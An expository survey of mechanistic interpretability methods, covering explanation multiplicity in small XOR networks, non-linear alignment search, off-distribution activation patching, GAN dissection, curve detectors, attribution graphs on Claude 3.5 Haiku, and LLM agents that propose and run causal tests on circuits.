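The rotation gives two explanations of one network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests in a network small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both A and B" or "A without B, or B without A". Explaining the network means finding which gates it computes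 and where.

The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron consistently with its activations. There were about 536 ways per circuit on average, which gave more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network.

They also worked in the other direction, as distributed alignment search does, by starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its variables. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, not counting those that merely extended another. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so perfect accuracy didn't show which one the network used.

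As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

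Some of these explanations may be compatible. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations, but a network can contain two working copies, much as GPT-2 has backup name movers. But redundancy can't explain why one circuit has hundreds of interpretations. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because more than one tied for simplest in their experiments.

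It isn't clear how far this carries over to language models, which have to do many things with the same neurons. Méloux and colleagues searched only the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and still found 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears in large models should show why.

### When the mapping does the work

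Distributed alignment search normally searches only linear directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction. They replaced the rotation with any reversible function of a layer's activations, patched some of the function's outputs, and then reversed the function to get the new activations.

They proved that, under five assumptions, such a function can match *any* network to *any* algorithm for the task with perfect interchange accuracy. The assumptions are:

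- The possible inputs can be listed, as all strings of text can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- Every layer has activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the activations still encode the whole input. A sufficiently flexible function can recover the input from them, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the patch, and output activations that produce that answer. The function then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

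Their experiments suggest that the fifth assumption isn't essential in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a version of the names task in which the algorithm's variable was the order of the names. With a flexible function, interchange accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the largest model, a reversible network with eight layers gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

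The theorem guarantees only that a suitable function exists. That function could depend on every detail of the network and its inputs, and it might be impossible to learn from limited examples or might fail on new ones. However, Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on prompts they had kept out of training, so testing on similar new prompts isn't enough to detect a mapping that performs the computation itself.

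A perfect interchange accuracy therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how flexible the mapping was. Restricting the mapping to linear directions is a sensible precaution, and running the same search on an untrained network shows how much accuracy the mapping can achieve without anything the network learned. But the restriction assumes that the model stores information linearly, which may not be true of some concepts. It also doesn't rule out misleading results, since the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP was linear.

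### Activations that never occur naturally

In the three-unit network, every natural activation has the form (x, 0, x). The patch along the misleading mix produces (3, 2, 1), and the patch on the third unit produces (1, 0, 5). No input can produce either of these activations.

Grant and colleagues show that patching commonly produces activations outside the natural range. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. If an experimenter takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough pairs, patching single coordinates will produce a point outside a region of almost any shape. The exception is a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

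Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in real models for three methods: patching along the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search. In each case, the changed activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods or their findings wrong.

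When a patch shifts activations to unusual values, whether this does any harm depends on how later layers respond. If they ignore the shift, it doesn't undermine a claim about the output, but it can also activate a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, a − 10), and a never exceeds 8 on real inputs. A patch that pushes a to 12 turns this unit on, and the answer may change as predicted through a pathway the model doesn't use on real inputs. The patch might also have side effects that appear only on prompts the researcher didn't test.

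The same shift can be harmless for one claim and harmful for another. In the three-unit network, both unusual activations produce the same output as (5, 0, 5), the natural activation for x = 5. They support the claim that the patch makes the network behave as if the input were 5, but they can't show which unit carries the input.

Grant and colleagues propose an extra training term that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, it reduced the gap between the two without lowering interchange accuracy. A modified version improved results on unfamiliar inputs in small artificial tasks. They present the approach as a first step because it is meant to reduce every shift from natural activations, without identifying which shifts matter.

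*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses how to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. It notes that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so there are no correct answers to test a method against. One obvious measure is the distance between the patched activation and the natural ones. In the three-unit network, if the third unit is taken as the carrier, this measure makes the wrong patch look better. The patch on the third unit lands about 2.83 from the nearest natural activation, while the patch along the misleading mix lands about 2.45 away.

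### Looking at the direction before and after the patch

Distance is more informative when measured in the part of the activation that later layers use. Two plots can show whether a patch puts that part into an unusual state.

The first plot shows natural activations along the connected part of the direction, with prompts coloured by the property the direction is supposed to encode. For the MLP direction in GPT-2, the two name orders separate much more clearly along the disconnected part than along the connected part. The layer's activations therefore encode the information, but mostly in the part that can't affect the layer's output. In the residual stream, the two orders separate clearly along the direction that shifts the name movers' attention.

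The second plot compares the layer's output with and without the patch, along a direction that later components are known to use. Makelov and colleagues used the direction that shifts the name movers' attention. The MLP's output differed only weakly between the two name orders without the patch, but the difference was large and reversed with it. The patch had made the MLP produce a strong signal that it doesn't normally produce in this task.

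Wu and colleagues warn that plots of activations can't support causal claims by themselves, citing the GPT-4 neuron descriptions that predicted activations but not effects. That is a fair objection to treating the first plot as proof that the connected part is dormant. But the plots are useful alongside the patch because they show whether the patch's effect comes from a state the model reaches naturally. If the connected part ranges from −1 to 1 on ordinary prompts and the patch sets it to 4, the researcher can write that forcing it to 4 changes the answer. To claim that the model uses this direction, they would need to show a similar effect with patched values between −1 and 1.

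## Full investigations that go from inspection to intervention

### Removing trees and adding doors

The effect of an intervention on an image generator is visible because the output is a picture. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs) that turn lists of random numbers into realistic images of churches, bedrooms, conference rooms and other scenes. The later layers of a GAN produce the picture from an intermediate layer alone, so that layer must contain information about whether the picture will have trees. Bau and colleagues wanted to know whether a small set of units controls the trees.

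Each unit was one channel of a layer, with a coarse grid of activations covering the picture. The researchers enlarged each grid to the size of the picture, marked where the activation was above a threshold, and used intersection over union to compare the marked region with the regions that a separate program labelled as tables, sofas and so on. If a unit's region covers 60 pixels, a table covers 74, and they share 34, then together they cover 100 pixels and the score is 34/100 = 0.34. One unit in the dining-room network had this score for tables of many colours, materials and shapes. It was one of 31 units in its 512-unit layer that matched tables or parts of tables.

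People also described the units of a living-room network from their top-activating images. At least half of the descriptions agreed for 201 of the 512 units. The program confidently labelled 154 of these, and raters accepted 149 of its labels. The five failures arose because the people's descriptions and the program's labels were based on different samples of images. For example, people called one unit "sofa" after seeing its top 20 images, but in a sample of 1,000 it was active mostly on ceilings. The program also had no label for the white bars at the top and bottom of some pictures, which people recognised easily.

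If some units cause trees, setting them to zero should remove trees and switching them on should add some. Bau and colleagues define the average causal effect of a set of units U on a class of object c as

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_inserted)] − E[s_c(x_ablated)],

where s_c indicates which parts of a picture show the object and E is the average over pictures and locations. To insert an object, they set the units to their average activation at places where the object normally appears.

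Objects usually depend on several units, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. The researchers therefore gave every unit a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly to change it. They started from the overlap scores and adjusted the numbers to increase the causal effect while keeping them small, then kept the 20 units with the highest numbers. Because the search selected units by their effect, its success doesn't show that every unit with a high overlap score helps cause its object.

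In conference rooms, zeroing 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared, and windows in bedrooms were about as hard to remove. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the network has learned that the scene always contains it, but they didn't test this. Many more than 20 units may also contribute to chairs, so that the others still produce them. Training a network on bedrooms, half of them without windows, would help separate the two explanations.

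Inserting objects also had limits. When the researchers switched on 20 door units at one location in a church scene, a door appeared if the location was on a building, but not if it was in the sky or on a tree. The door's size and style suited the building. The same change affected later layers more near buildings than near trees or sky, so those layers evidently suppress doors in unsuitable places, but how they do so remained an open question.

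The study's clearest control concerns visual faults. In about ten minutes, a person looked at the ten images that most activated each unit and flagged 20 units whose images had obvious defects. Zeroing these units reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the changed image to the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for random units. The test images all had high activations on the flagged units, so the gain for an average image is probably smaller. The evidence that object units are specific is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which trees disappear while buildings remain.

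### Ten neurons that detect curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) is entirely about ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. It splits the idea that these neurons detect curves into four claims: curves themselves activate the neurons, rather than something that tends to accompany curves; the neurons respond to many kinds of curve; they have no second, unrelated role; and together they cover all orientations.

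The researchers first used feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when the procedure rewarded variety. Because such images show only the extreme of a neuron's range, the researchers also looked at photographs from across the whole range of neuron 379. Curves at its preferred orientation activated it strongly, while curves that were too flat or slightly rotated activated it weakly. Curves more than 45 degrees off produced the most negative values, measured before the network sets negatives to zero.

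Many of the photographs that activated unit 379 most strongly showed clocks, so someone who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the weights that connect them to unit 379. When they generated an image of what the result represented, it showed curves.

Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images into four groups without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The groups differed clearly in activation, but strong activations are so rare that most of the images he would class as curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all. When the researchers weighted images by activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise. Images of what had activated the neuron showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, but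 people interpreted those images knowing what they hoped to find, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence from the blind labels.

The researchers then drew their own curves. Simple drawings raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. They also tested angles, which could have counted against their interpretation, because a neuron that responded to any shape with the right orientation should respond strongly to angles too. The neuron responded less to angles than to curves, and its response grew as the corners became rounder. The researchers also report, as a weakness, that barely visible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

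All these experiments change the input, so they show what activates the neurons but not how the network uses them. In their next study, *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out from the weights how earlier neurons for lines and edges combine into curve detectors. They then reconstructed this mechanism in a small artificial network by setting its weights by hand. Its curve neurons had about the same activations as the original ones on drawn curves of many radii and orientations, but they handled colour and texture less well.

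Reconstruction and ablation test different things. Ablating the natural neurons can show that the classifier needs them, even if nobody understands how they work. A working reconstruction shows that the researchers' explanation is good enough to produce curve detection. It doesn't prove that InceptionV1 uses exactly the same algorithm, since different algorithms can give the same activations. It also doesn't show which image classes depend on curves. To find that out, researchers would have to change the neurons inside the classifier and measure the effect on its outputs.

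The ten curve-detector neurons left gaps in the range of orientations. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's early layers and found further curve detectors that fill some of these gaps. Some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable turned out to contribute to interpretable features. The original account of individual neurons was careful but incomplete, because some curve detectors are spread over several neurons.

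### How an attribution graph is made

A large language model has far too many units to study each one this way. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a method for finding the units involved in producing one output from one prompt. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram whose arrows show how much each unit contributes to other units and to the output.

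The method begins by replacing the model's MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLPs' outputs instead of rebuilding its own input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When the researchers substituted their largest transcoder for the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the new model's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

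To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output at each layer. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation at their values from the original model's run. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because of the added errors. The two may still reach that output in different ways.

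Freezing these parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the value

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t),

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the total weight of the direct paths between them. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, the arrow is worth 1.5. The sum of all arrows into a feature is its value before the threshold that decides whether it is active.

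Even a short prompt can give millions of arrows, so the researchers remove those that matter little. They take the absolute value of every arrow and rescale the arrows into each feature so that they sum to 1. If A is now the table of these rescaled values, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. For example, if "Texas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "say Austin" and "Dallas" supplies 0.8 of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has a strength of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

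The table shows how much this pruning removes from a graph for one prompt about an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features still in the graph. Pruned features and the added errors both count as unexplained.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
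| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to read at a glance therefore leaves out a lot. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes, so the last step is to group them by hand. A researcher reads examples of text that activate each feature, checks which tokens it promotes and which other features it connects to, and puts features with similar roles into one box. In the acronym graph, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the answer, so they share a box. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. The published diagrams combine calculated arrows with human decisions about which features belong together.

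### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could do this by recalling a memorised link between the two cities, or by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. The graph showed both a path through "Texas" features and a more direct one.

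It also led to two predictions. Suppressing the "Dallas" features should weaken "Texas" but not the features that promote naming a capital, and suppressing the "capital" features should weaken those features but not "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, and both predictions were correct. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the "say a capital" features made it complete the sentence with words that weren't capitals.

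In the more convincing test, the researchers swapped one state's features for another's. They ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model might have stopped it from saying "Austin", but would be unlikely to make it name the capital of the substituted state. Other swaps worked too, although places that weren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

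These experiments have limits. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original activation, but feature activations never fall below zero in a normal run. They also hold the changed activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore give most weight to effects on the model's answer.

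Ameisen and colleagues say they usually tried several layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect. A fair comparison with random groups of features would need the same search over layers. The swap shows that the path through "Texas" can determine the answer, but it doesn't show how much of the original "Austin" came from that path and how much from the shortcut.

### How often the graphs help

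Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to measure precisely, and the examples they present are all successes. Even these examples explain only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt. The one-quarter figure is a judgement by people who know the tool well and choose their own prompts, so it may not apply to other users.

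A common reason for failure is that the graph doesn't explain attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the answer, but not that an attention head found it because the word "Aunt" came before it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

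The transcoder may also miss the relevant computation. When the model refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were reconstruction errors, so nobody could trace the refusal back to those words. The standard graph also shows only active features, so it omits a feature that matters if something else has kept that feature inactive.

Features can also be narrower than their labels. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A feature labeled "say *during*" from one prompt might be inactive on another.

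The team could check its labels for arithmetic features thoroughly, by plotting a feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 instead of reading sample texts. The plots showed that several labels were wrong. For example, the team had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because of what followed it in the sample texts, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues expect such mistakes to be worse for features related to refusal, where nobody can list all the possible inputs.

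Interventions on the sum 36 + 59 gave mixed results. When the researchers suppressed features for numbers ending in 6, the model's answer changed from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

The broader tests were also mixed. Across many pairs of features, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. One layer after an intervention, changes in the replacement model resembled those in the real model, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the match got much worse over later layers, so a short path in a graph is a better guide to the real model than a long one.

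Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its weights aren't public. They can run similar experiments with circuit-tracer, an open-source library that came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in 2025. It uses existing transcoders to compute attribution graphs for models with public weights, such as Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Users can label and share the graphs on Neuronpedia, and change features to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

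### Agents that propose and run tests

Language models can now run much of this process. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyVE, a system that explains the parts of a circuit that has already been located. For each part, an agent looks at activations or attention patterns, proposes a role, and writes and runs code for an intervention that tests the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times.

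In June 2026, the researchers tested HyVE on 84 small transformers with 163 parts whose roles they knew because each network had learned to follow a known program. One network computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". In a successful run, the agent noticed that the first layer's MLP produced outputs of a different size on "x" and proposed that it detects that letter. It planned to patch the MLP's activations from "x" to other letters and vice versa, and predicted that the outputs would shift as if the letter had changed.

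The agents' scores depended on which model ran them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the descriptions, including their own, and the researchers kept the lower of the two scores.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role description, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
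| Correct description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Same, without the first look | 59% | 57% | 73% | 23% |
| Same, without the causal test | 60% | 65% | 69% | 24% |
| Soundness of test plans, from 0 to 2 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because there were only five types of role and an agent that always chose the most common one would be right for 72 of the 163 parts, or 44%. The descriptions were much less accurate than the types.

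Most failures came after a hypothesis had been proposed. In a sample of 17 parts, the three strongest models nearly always proposed a hypothesis that fitted their observations, but their tests were often incomplete or their code crashed. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, yet almost half of its code failed. In a weaker test, the agent claimed that an MLP transforms each token separately, then planned to ablate the MLP's three most active neurons. A large effect would have shown that those neurons mattered, but not that the MLP transforms each token separately.

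Removing the initial inspection reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's task accuracy by 18 percentage points, while removing the causal test reduced it by 10. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the causal test made the larger difference. Inspection helps agents find the right answer, but without a causal test, users can't tell a correct guess from a wrong one.

Agents may not run such tests unless the system requires them. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. Claude Code described the whole task correctly 76.7% of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model. But it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. It relied on observation in 12 others, and inferred the answer from the example inputs and outputs in the remaining four, without loading the network.

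The researchers also tried HyVE on ten parts of a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Some parts seemed important because their activations predicted the right answer, but ablating them had little effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight parts correctly and two partly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong, often because it mistook a part that predicts the answer for one that causes it. One circuit is too little evidence to rank the models, especially since Gemini had described the small networks best.

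*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system of the same name that also chooses what to investigate. The researchers gave it a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work and a library of 32 methods. Separate agents propose hypotheses, run experiments, check whether supported results hold under other methods, datasets or models, and decide what to revise. The researchers had the system reproduce experiments from 16 published papers, and report that it was more reliable than Claude Code and an earlier AI-scientist system.

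In one study, Mechanist looked for attention heads in Pythia-1B that handle conflicting beliefs. If a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, the model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is and "Los Angeles" when asked where James believes it is. Mechanist ranked heads by their importance to each kind of question and then zeroed the top-ranked ones. Zeroing one head reduced accuracy on questions about James's belief from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on questions about reality was still 0.71. Zeroing three other heads reduced accuracy on questions about reality from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on questions about James's belief to 1.00.

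The model's ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed in the first experiment, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. But a model could get the perfect score in the second experiment without tracking beliefs. If it always repeated the location in the prompt, it would answer every question about James correctly, though it would always be wrong about reality. The three "belief heads" may therefore favour facts learned in training over statements in the prompt, whether or not anyone believes those statements. Replacing "James believes" with "an old leaflet says" would help to show whether the heads respond to beliefs in particular or to any statement in the prompt.

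### How much should rest on inspection

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on inspection. Leavitt and Morcos, who had studied selective units, argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that the field relied too much on intuition and needed hypotheses that experiments could refute. Selective units are a good example, since looking at more pictures of horses would never have shown that a unit that responds to horses matters little to overall accuracy.

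One reply is that researchers have to see something before they can write a useful hypothesis about it. Nobody would have thought to test neuron 379 with rounded corners before noticing that it responded to curves. A refutable hypothesis can also be about the wrong thing, as the prediction about overall accuracy was for the bed unit.

Chris Olah and his co-authors defend qualitative work more broadly. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compare the study of neurons and their connections to early work with microscopes. Lindsey and colleagues, who include Olah, add that interpretability is still looking for its basic concepts, and that descriptive work in biology led to many later theories. They think a method is ultimately best judged by the discoveries it makes possible. Scores can also mislead. In one case, descriptions of features in random transformers scored about as well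 as descriptions of features in trained ones. A field that adopts a fixed score too early may improve its scores without learning much about its models.

The comparison is flawed because people also see patterns where there is nothing special to find. Annotators of BERT found themes for random directions as often as for neurons, and more careful reading wouldn't have removed those themes. The curve study is persuasive because it combined visual inspection with tests that could fail, including blind labels and drawings of angles. Feature visualisations alone would have been much less convincing.

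Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, separates research into phases. During exploration, the researcher tries to learn quickly about a model and may not have a hypothesis yet. Later, the researcher picks specific hypotheses and tries to disprove them. This separation removes much of the disagreement between those who demand refutable claims and those who defend open-ended inspection, because they are mainly talking about different phases.

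Exploration and testing are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic's team fixed its labels before the interventions, which is part of testing, but chose the layer after seeing which gave the largest effect, which is closer to exploration. Bau and colleagues likewise searched for the 20 units that affected an object most. Measuring the effect on new pictures guards against a lucky result, but it can't show that the units a person would have picked by eye have the same effect. To show that, a researcher has to pick the units by eye before ablating them.

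*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's team, takes a more practical position. It recommends choosing a task with a measurable result, trying the simplest method first, and judging an explanation by whether it helps. The faulty GAN units show the appeal of this approach, because a change based on ten minutes of looking at pictures improved the images, while a random change didn't. Earlier in 2025, the team had also found that probes trained on sparse-autoencoder features detected harmful requests less well than ordinary probes, which nobody could have learned from how clear the features' top examples were.

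Usefulness is a weaker guide to how a model works, since even the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP can steer the model towards the other name. The answers to some questions also have no immediate use. Knowing that Claude 3.5 Haiku can reach "Austin" through "Texas" doesn't improve any product, but it is evidence that the model didn't only memorise the answer.

In Mechanist's study of beliefs, the researchers report that strengthening the relevant heads at the right moment made models' answers more accurate. That may be enough for someone who wants better answers, but it doesn't settle whether the heads represent beliefs or only balance the prompt against what the model learned in training, since strengthening them could help in either case.
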